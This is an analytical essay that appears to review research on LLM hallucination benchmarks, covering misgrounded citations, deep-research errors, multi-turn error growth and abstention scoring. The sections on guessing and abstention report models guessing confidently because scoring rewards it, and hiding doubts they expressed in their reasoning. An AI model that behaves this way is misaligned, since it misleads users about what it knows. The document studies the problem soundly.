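They call an answer misgrounded if its statement is correct but the cited source does not support it. Their example is a statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about the questioning of suspects. They consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can discover an invented case by looking it up, but has to read and understand a real one to find that it doesn't support the claim.

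In medicine, the clearest evidence comes from SourceCheckup, an automatic checker that compares each statement in an answer with the sources given for it. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early account of the project, reports that models without web access gave working web addresses only 40–70% of the time. GPT-4 with search invented no addresses, but nearly half of its answers contained at least one statement that its references did not support. The checker agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, about as often as HalluHard's judge agreed with its annotators on content.

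*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that about 30% of the statements made by GPT-4o with web search lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. The 30% is close to Opus's 29.2% in HalluHard's medical domain, but the questions and the strictness of the checks differ.

Wu and colleagues' two figures also suggest that errors cluster, because independent errors at that rate would have affected well over half of the answers with several statements. If HalluHard's errors cluster in the same way, many of Opus's answers with search may contain no unsupported claims.

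In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists rather than an automatic judge assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The journalists came from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. They found that sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini and below 25% for each of the other three assistants.

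Missing citations counted as sourcing problems too, so these figures cover more than HalluHard's two checks. Search Engine Journal reported that the journalists used the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI assistants from their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, so it is less likely that the errors came from a lack of access to their articles.

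### More searching does not guarantee better support

Newer studies look at deep-research systems, which run many searches and combine the results into a long, cited report. If too little searching were the only cause of unsupported claims, these systems should make few of them.

Onweller and colleagues tested this by limiting how many times a model could use its tools, from 2 up to 150. As the limit rose, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. Throughout, more than 92% of the links worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models were overloaded with information and mixed up what they had read in different places.

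This is plausible, but the limit on tool use may also have changed what the models wrote. A model limited to two tool calls will probably write a short report with simple claims, while one allowed 150 can include many specific details, each of which needs support. To separate the two effects, someone would have to keep the claims the same and vary only the amount of material.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where errors arise in three open-source deep-research systems. In these systems, some language models summarise web pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and one, the orchestrator, assembles the final report. The researchers checked sentences from each stage against the material given to the model at that stage, so they did not count errors inherited from earlier stages against that model.

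In a system called MS-Agent, GPT-5-nano summarized single documents and made a mistake in only one of 110 sentences. The same model did worst in HalluHard, where it worked from memory. Even a weak model can apparently summarize a page accurately when it is given only that page.

Combining documents was much harder. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the summaries that covered all the results of a search at once had mistakes in 62% of sentences, including missing and incomplete citations as well as invented content. In AI-Q's final reports, 85% of the errors arose when the orchestrator put the report together, and about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations.

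These figures are approximate because the automatic checker matched the human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences. The basic finding still suggests keeping the original text available for as long as possible. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and replaced the intermediate notes with excerpts from the sources. The share of claims that their citations supported rose by only 5%, so condensed notes were just part of the problem.

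Search does not entirely prevent invented sources either. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems with search. They classified an address as invented if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, 3–13% of the addresses were invented, though the true figure may be lower because the archive does not have every page.

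Google's deep-research agent did worst, inventing 13.3% of the web addresses it cited, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's. Every dead address cited by four other OpenAI models was missing from the web archive. Rao and colleagues think these models may have written some addresses without taking them from the search results.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program that checks whether links work and let models use it while answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-nano benefited much less because it kept proposing links that the program had flagged. No comparably simple program can check whether a page supports a claim, because that requires understanding both.

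### Should only scores with search count?

Florian Brand, who criticised HalluHard for testing code without the usual programming tools, also thinks only the scores with search matter. Maksym Andriushchenko replied that AI agents cannot practically search for every statement they make.

Brand is right about many of the uses that HalluHard imitates. Someone who asks for legal citations with exact page numbers should use a model with search, and in research and medicine the scores without search mostly show how badly models cite from memory. Scores without search can also lead people to choose the wrong model. A researcher who compared Opus and GPT-5.2-thinking on those scores would have picked the one that did much worse with search.

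Andriushchenko's argument applies better to agents that work through long tasks, which may rely on hundreds of small facts about software, files or earlier results. The search fees are tiny, but reading the pages costs more, and the agent has to wait for every search before continuing. Onweller and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that searching for everything would make an agent's statements more reliable.

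An agent has to rely on memory for some statements and search for others, so both scores are informative. But neither measures how well a model chooses between memory and search, which depends on whether it can tell when its memory is unreliable.

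## How error rates change from turn to turn

On HalluHard, hallucination rates rise over the three turns of a conversation in law, research and medicine, but fall in programming. Fan and colleagues think the rates rise because models build on their own earlier mistakes. The published results can't rule out another explanation, that the follow-up questions are harder to answer with sources.

The headline scores don't show these trends because they average the three turns. A one-turn version of the benchmark would give lower error rates in the three domains with citations and a higher error rate in programming.

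According to The Decoder, the error rate rose with each additional turn in every model tested. Some models' rates were already so high that they could not rise much. GPT-5-nano averaged 96.9% on research questions, so its first-turn rate must have been at least 90.7%, assuming equal numbers of claims per turn. Rates on legal questions could rise further, since most models averaged between 45% and 70%.

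In each of these domains, a turn contributes at most 500 checked claims per model. At an error rate of 50%, that gives a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points, even if the claims are independent. A small rise in one model could therefore be chance, but a rise across many models and three domains probably isn't.

### Repeated wrong references

The target model's input includes its own earlier answers, along with any sources it has invented. Fan and colleagues often saw the same wrong citation in several turns, and argue that the model's earlier mistakes make further errors more likely.

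As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from the first answers to research questions came up again in later answers.

| Model | Wrong references | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
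| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Repeated references are too few to explain most of the later errors. GPT-5.2 repeated the most, with 34. Its second and third turns supplied up to 1,000 checked claims, of which about 794 would have failed at the model's average research failure rate of 79.4%. If all 34 repeated references appeared in both later answers and supported one checked claim each time, they would account for 68 failures, or about 9%. The same calculation for Opus gives 20 failures out of about 840, or 2%.

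The effect on the hallucination rate would be smaller still, because without the repeated reference the model would have cited something else, and most of its research claims failed anyway. If the replacements had failed at the usual rate, repetition would have added about 14 failures (1.4 percentage points) for GPT-5.2 and about 3 for Opus, increases that would be hard to tell from chance.

This estimate is rough, because Fan and colleagues do not say whether they counted all references or only those in the sampled claims, and one reference can support several claims. But the true figure would have to be almost six times the estimate for repetition to explain even half of GPT-5.2's later failures.

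The table also doesn't include how often models repeat *correct* references, which is needed as a baseline. Follow-up questions stay on the same subject, so citing a paper twice is often reasonable. If GPT-5.2 also repeats a fifth of its correct references, its 20.5% shows only that it tends to reuse sources. A wrong citation might also recur because the model recalls the same false information each time, in which case it would probably appear in a new conversation too.

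However, an early mistake can lead to later errors even if the model doesn't repeat a reference. A model that has misdescribed a real paper may repeat the misdescription, which the table doesn't count. The user model may also ask for details of an invented study, and the target model then has to admit the mistake or invent more. The low counts make it unlikely that copied references are the main cause of later errors, but they don't rule out these other effects.

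### Harder follow-up questions

Fan and colleagues attribute the trend in programming to the kinds of questions asked. The conversations start with a broad request ("build X") and move to narrower ones ("fix this function" or "why is this query slow"), which give the model fewer opportunities to invent code.

The same change could raise the error rate in the other domains, where narrower questions tend to need more obscure sources. The target model has probably also used the best-known sources in its first answer and needs less familiar ones later.

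The programming results are also hard to explain if models build on their own mistakes. The target model's invented functions stay in the conversation history, just as its invented legal cases do, yet it makes fewer programming errors as the conversation continues. Earlier mistakes may still cause some new errors, while the easier questions prevent more. But if changes in the questions can reverse the trend in one domain, they could also cause much of the rise in the others.

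The fall in programming may also have simpler causes. Because one invented item makes a whole answer count as a failure, shorter programs in later turns would lower the rate even if the model were just as prone to inventing things. An opening request for five libraries may also lead the model to invent some, while a follow-up about one of them does not.

### How to separate the two explanations

To separate these explanations, researchers could take conversations in which the first answer contained errors and correct those errors without changing the answer's length or style. They could then ask the target model the original follow-up question with both the original history and the corrected one, in separate runs.

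If the model made fewer mistakes after the corrected answer, its earlier errors must have been contributing to later ones. If the error rate stayed the same, still above the first-turn rate, the cause would be the harder question or the longer history. Asking the follow-up in a new conversation, reworded to make sense on its own, would help distinguish these two causes.

Some follow-ups ask about a source that doesn't exist. These make no sense once the corrected answer removes that source, so the researchers would have to analyse them separately. The corrected answer also gives the model good references to copy, so a fair comparison would look at claims that cite new sources as well as at the overall error rate.

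Fan and colleagues did not run this experiment, although its result would matter to users. If a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones, users can reduce errors by starting a new conversation or removing the bad citations. If the later questions are simply harder, a new conversation won't help much, and users need a model with better knowledge or access to the sources.

### Experiments with planted errors

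Other researchers have manipulated a model's history directly, though on simpler tasks. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which Fan and colleagues cite, Sinha, Arun and colleagues studied why models fail at long tasks made of easy steps. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

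Even a model whose accuracy stays constant will eventually make a mistake on a long task. If it gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of a flawless run fell below one half within 15 turns because its accuracy per step was also falling.

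(HalluHard measures each turn separately, so the simple accumulation of mistakes can't explain its rising rates either.)

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error did not automatically make the next answer count as wrong.

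When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the conversation itself lowers their accuracy. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect under the same conditions. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose, even in the large models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

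This is good evidence that a model's errors can cause further errors, because the researchers changed the errors and kept the task the same. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect in HalluHard, where there are only two earlier answers instead of 99 and the model's main difficulty is remembering obscure sources. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests of AI agents, including web shopping, but these too involve sequences of actions rather than cited facts.

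The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, may make it less likely to continue the pattern in the conversation. The models also no longer had their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have processed each turn independently. Their reasoning did not refer to earlier answers.

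Removing the earlier history also helped models without thinking, while telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

If the result for thinking models carried over to HalluHard, their error rates should rise little or not at all. The Decoder's description suggests that they did rise, which favours harder questions as the explanation. However, HalluHard's follow-ups are about the earlier answers, so a thinking model can't ignore its history as easily as it can in an adding task. Thinking was associated with a lower share of repeated references in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, but a higher share in GPT-5.

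*Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often a model solved harder problems with and without wrong answers planted in its earlier turns, using 50 attempts at each problem. For Gemma2 9B, a small open-weight model, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.30 with two planted errors, 0.07 with five and about zero with ten. A correlation near zero means that the model's normal success rate on a problem hardly predicts its success rate after the errors, so even problems it could usually solve were at risk.

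Results on a set of spatial puzzles varied among larger models. With two planted errors, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures measure whether the same problems stayed easy, not how much accuracy fell, so they can't show how many of HalluHard's errors have this cause.

### Mistakes the model could have recognised

An early mistake can also lead a model to make claims that it would otherwise reject. In an earlier study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, models often gave wrong answers to questions from three datasets and then supported them with at least one false claim. When asked about those claims separately, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of them as wrong, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94%.

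The earlier study found this within single answers, but a similar check would work for HalluHard. Researchers could take the wrong citations from the third turn and ask the same model, in a new conversation, whether each source exists and supports the claim. If the model rejected many of them, the earlier conversation probably caused the errors. If it accepted them or couldn't tell, it more likely lacked the knowledge. That seems more likely for little-known papers than for the simpler facts in the earlier study.

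### Conversations that reveal the task gradually

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on long conversations, though it studied a different situation from HalluHard. It compared the performance of 15 models when they received full instructions at once and when a simulated user revealed the instructions over several turns. Across six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower in the longer conversations. The models became somewhat less capable and much less reliable, and they usually did not recover after making a mistake.

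This result may not support Fan and colleagues' account, because the models in that study were missing information in the early turns. A model that guesses what the user wants may give a wrong answer and then keep trying to repair it. HalluHard's opening questions are complete, and each follow-up is a new question rather than a missing part of the old one. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show how much HalluHard's rates should rise.

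The cause of that drop is also disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misunderstand what the user intends. They report that a method for reducing these misunderstandings made the drop substantially smaller in a range of models. If they are right, much of the problem lies in communication between the user and the model, which in HalluHard depends partly on the user model.

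## Obscure facts, invented facts and when models decline to answer

Fan and colleagues conclude that models are especially prone to hallucinate about niche items, meaning real things that rarely appear in training data. Their evidence comes from a separate experiment with 350 short questions, which models could decline to answer. HalluHard's main scores can't show this pattern because they combine research questions based on little-cited papers with ones based on famous papers.

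### The 350 short questions

Fan and colleagues prepared seven groups of 50 questions. Research papers and artworks each have two groups, one about niche items and one about invented ones. The niche papers have fewer than 50 citations, and the niche artworks are by lesser-known artists who showed them in local galleries. History, geography and science have one group each, about facts that are either extremely obscure or made up.

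| Group | What a sample question asks for |
|---|---|
| Research, niche | The DOI (permanent identifier) of a paper on COVID-19 plasma donors, which has six citations |
| Research, invented | The authors of "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials" |
| Arts, niche | The dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar |
| Arts, invented | The gallery that represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte |
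| History | The municipal archivist of Port-Lys in 1564, and the number he gave to a ledger |
| Geography | The elevation of Mount Everbriar, and the country that has it in a national park |
| Science | The amino acid sequence of a protein called Translocase-Z |

The questions about papers and artworks come from templates. Those about a paper cover its authors, their institution, the year, the journal or the DOI. Those about an artwork cover its maker, date, medium, museum department, or culture or period. The same templates are used for real and invented items, so the only difference should be whether the item exists.

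In both research and the arts, models gave wrong answers more often about niche items and declined to answer more often when the item was invented. The subject seemed to make little difference.

This result is stronger than it may look, because any author a model names for an invented paper is wrong, whereas it could name the right author of a real one. Wrong answers were still more common for real papers.

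Models also declined much more often than in HalluHard's long answers, probably because a model writing a long answer can skip a detail it lacks, such as a paper's sample size, and write about something else. When a question asks only for the DOI, the model has to guess or decline.

### Why a faint trace might lead to a guess

Fan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from traces in the training data. An invented paper has usually left none. A real paper with six citations may have appeared in a few reference lists, which could be enough to make its title familiar but not enough for the model to recall its DOI. The model then has a small chance of guessing correctly, and they think its training has encouraged it to guess.

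The second part of this explanation relies on a point made by Kalai and colleagues. The usual scoring gives one point for a right answer and has no penalties, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of naming the right year for each of 1,000 obscure papers. If it always guesses, it scores about 100 points and makes about 900 false statements, whereas always declining would score zero and produce no false statements.

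Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a chosen confidence threshold. A model with probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers, and zero if it declines. The expression is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the expected score from answering at two levels of confidence.

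| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model is 10% sure | Model is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

A model can develop a habit of guessing without calculating that guesses raise its score. Developers choose training methods and models partly by test scores, so habits that raise scores tend to persist. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations.

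Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, showed how judging models by accuracy alone can discourage a developer from reducing hallucinations. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its two answers and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers in all four models but also removed some correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

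They recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, as some school exams do. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. Without that information, it has to apply the same level of caution to every question.

The argument fits the results on niche and invented items only if models have some way of telling real papers from invented ones. Guessing gains a little if the paper exists and nothing if it doesn't, so a model trained on such scores should guess more about real papers. Without any ability to tell them apart, it would guess equally often about both. The experiment therefore suggests that models can partly recognise when something doesn't exist, which Fan and colleagues say Bang and colleagues also found with HalluLens.

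HalluHard's main score doesn't reward guessing in the same way, because it counts failed claims against a model but not abstentions. A weak model can still improve its score by guessing, since an extra claim helps whenever it is less likely to fail than the model's average claim. Claude Opus 4.5 without search failed on 84% of research claims, so adding claims with only a 30% chance of passing would have improved its score.

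### What the short questions can't settle

The groups are small, so for a single model, a rate of 50% among 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the difference between two such groups has a margin of about 20 points. Testing more models on the same questions only partly reduces this uncertainty, because an unusually easy or hard set of titles would affect them all.

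Only the research and arts questions allow a comparison between obscure facts and invented ones. The other three groups mix the two, and Fan and colleagues describe their sample history question as "extremely obscure or fabricated", without saying which. A wrong answer in those groups could therefore support either side of the comparison.

The comparison in arts also has problems. The sample questions ask for dimensions and a gallery, neither of which is in the published templates, so the real and invented groups may not have been asked identical questions. A painting from a commercial gallery also may not be in any museum, in which case the question of which department houses it would have no right answer, even though the painting exists.

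A model may also be able to tell from style alone that a name is invented, without checking its memory. "Mount Everbriar" and "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sound as if a language model wrote them, though the invented paper on metamaterials is more convincing. It would be fairer to create new titles by changing one or two words in real ones, then check that nobody had used them.

Models don't always detect that something is invented. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, they usually complied when a request for code named a fictional package. Models may be more likely to accept a fictional package when asked for code than when asked about the package itself, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that results for invented papers and paintings apply to all invented things.

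A more basic limitation is that the questions are about bibliographic details. A DOI is close to an arbitrary string, so understanding a paper's subject doesn't help a model recall its DOI. The short questions don't cover what a paper found, so they can't show whether obscurity also leads models to misdescribe real sources, as they often do in HalluHard's long answers. Obscurity could explain the gap between Python and less common programming languages, but so could other factors.

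A more direct test of the hypothesis about faint traces would use papers ranging from no citations to several thousand. If the hypothesis is right, wrong answers should be rare for papers the model has never encountered, because it declines to answer, and for famous ones, because it knows the answer. They should be most common somewhere in between. Fan and colleagues compared only niche papers with invented ones, so they did not test whether wrong answers become rarer as papers become better known.

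### Thinking can raise or lower abstention

GPT-5.2-thinking declined to answer significantly more often than GPT-5.2 with thinking switched off, especially on niche items. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the opposite trend. Fan and colleagues propose that "effective thinking" makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge. This explains little unless we can tell whether thinking is effective without looking at the results.

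The main benchmark gives some support for this, since thinking lowered GPT-5.2's average hallucination rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's went from 75.8% to 76.8%. But GPT-5.2 doesn't seem to have improved by declining more, at least in law. The judge had 1,267 legal claims to check from GPT-5.2 without thinking and 1,472 with thinking at the default effort, whereas more abstention should have lowered the number. With thinking, the model also cited 882 distinct sources instead of 647, yet its hallucination rate in law fell from 46.4% to 33.5%. Thinking apparently helped it support its claims better in long answers.

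More thinking didn't bring steady gains either. GPT-5.2's legal rate was 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three levels.

The best evidence that reasoning can reduce abstention comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Others contain a false premise, depend on personal opinion or have no known answer.

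To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two models with versions trained further to reason. They compared Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on output from DeepSeek R1, and Qwen 2.5 32B with a reasoning model called s1.1. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often when they should have, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises.

In those subjects, Kirichenko and colleagues made questions unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

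The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have an internal sense of whether a problem can be solved but fail to act on it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because it rewards correct final answers and so favours definite ones. In Tülu 3, a separate series of models, abstention also fell after the training stage that rewarded checkable answers. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

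These findings don't necessarily conflict with the GPT-5.2 result. Most questions in AbstentionBench are unanswerable, so a model has to detect a flaw in the question. Questions about a niche paper's authors or DOI do have answers, so the model has to detect a gap in its own memory. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared models before and after extra training, whereas Fan and colleagues switched thinking on and off in models that had already had such training. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.2 to decline when it lacks an answer, which would have little to do with thinking itself. For now, a user can't assume that turning on thinking will make a model more or less likely to decline.

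### How much current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger benchmark, measures willingness to guess with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question is which county contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas court case. Models answer from memory, without search or other tools, and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

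The benchmark's net score adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested had more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth with a score of zero.

Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate:

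$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model got wrong out of all those it didn't answer correctly. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%.

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of its AA-Omniscience benchmark, with 3,000 questions, in October 2026. In the results from the start of November, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%.

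The hallucination rate of Google's models fell a great deal in a year. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*. The questions also changed, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that models scored only about two points lower on average on the new version, so easier questions can't explain the drop.

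In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues conclude that niche facts are an intrinsically difficult problem because new ones keep appearing. No model will ever know them all, but a model can avoid many wrong answers by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues had argued for this reason that hallucinations are not inevitable, and the low rates for Gemini 4 support their argument, at least for short questions.

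Hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience and HalluHard are not comparable. Supported claims lower HalluHard's rate and abstentions have no direct effect on it, whereas AA-Omniscience leaves correct answers out of the denominator and includes abstentions. AA-Omniscience also checks each answer against a known correct one and doesn't require sources. The two benchmarks can rank models differently. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on AA-Omniscience was far above Claude Sonnet 4.5's 48%, but its rate on HalluHard was slightly lower, at 61.9% against 65.6%.

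The published scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon show how much the choice of formula matters. The figures below are calculated from those scores and rounded. The last row gives wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers combined, which is roughly how HalluHard would calculate it.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
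| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Wrong share of answers given | 24% | 7% |

About three-quarters of Fable's answers are right. Its 69% hallucination rate means that when it doesn't know something, it usually answers anyway.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable is ahead if there is no penalty, and Gemini leads by 54 to 46 if each wrong answer loses a point. With a three-point penalty, Fable would score close to zero and Gemini about 45. Fable might have declined more often if its instructions had stated such a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to test this kind of adjustment. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis still gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate in its overall ranking of models.
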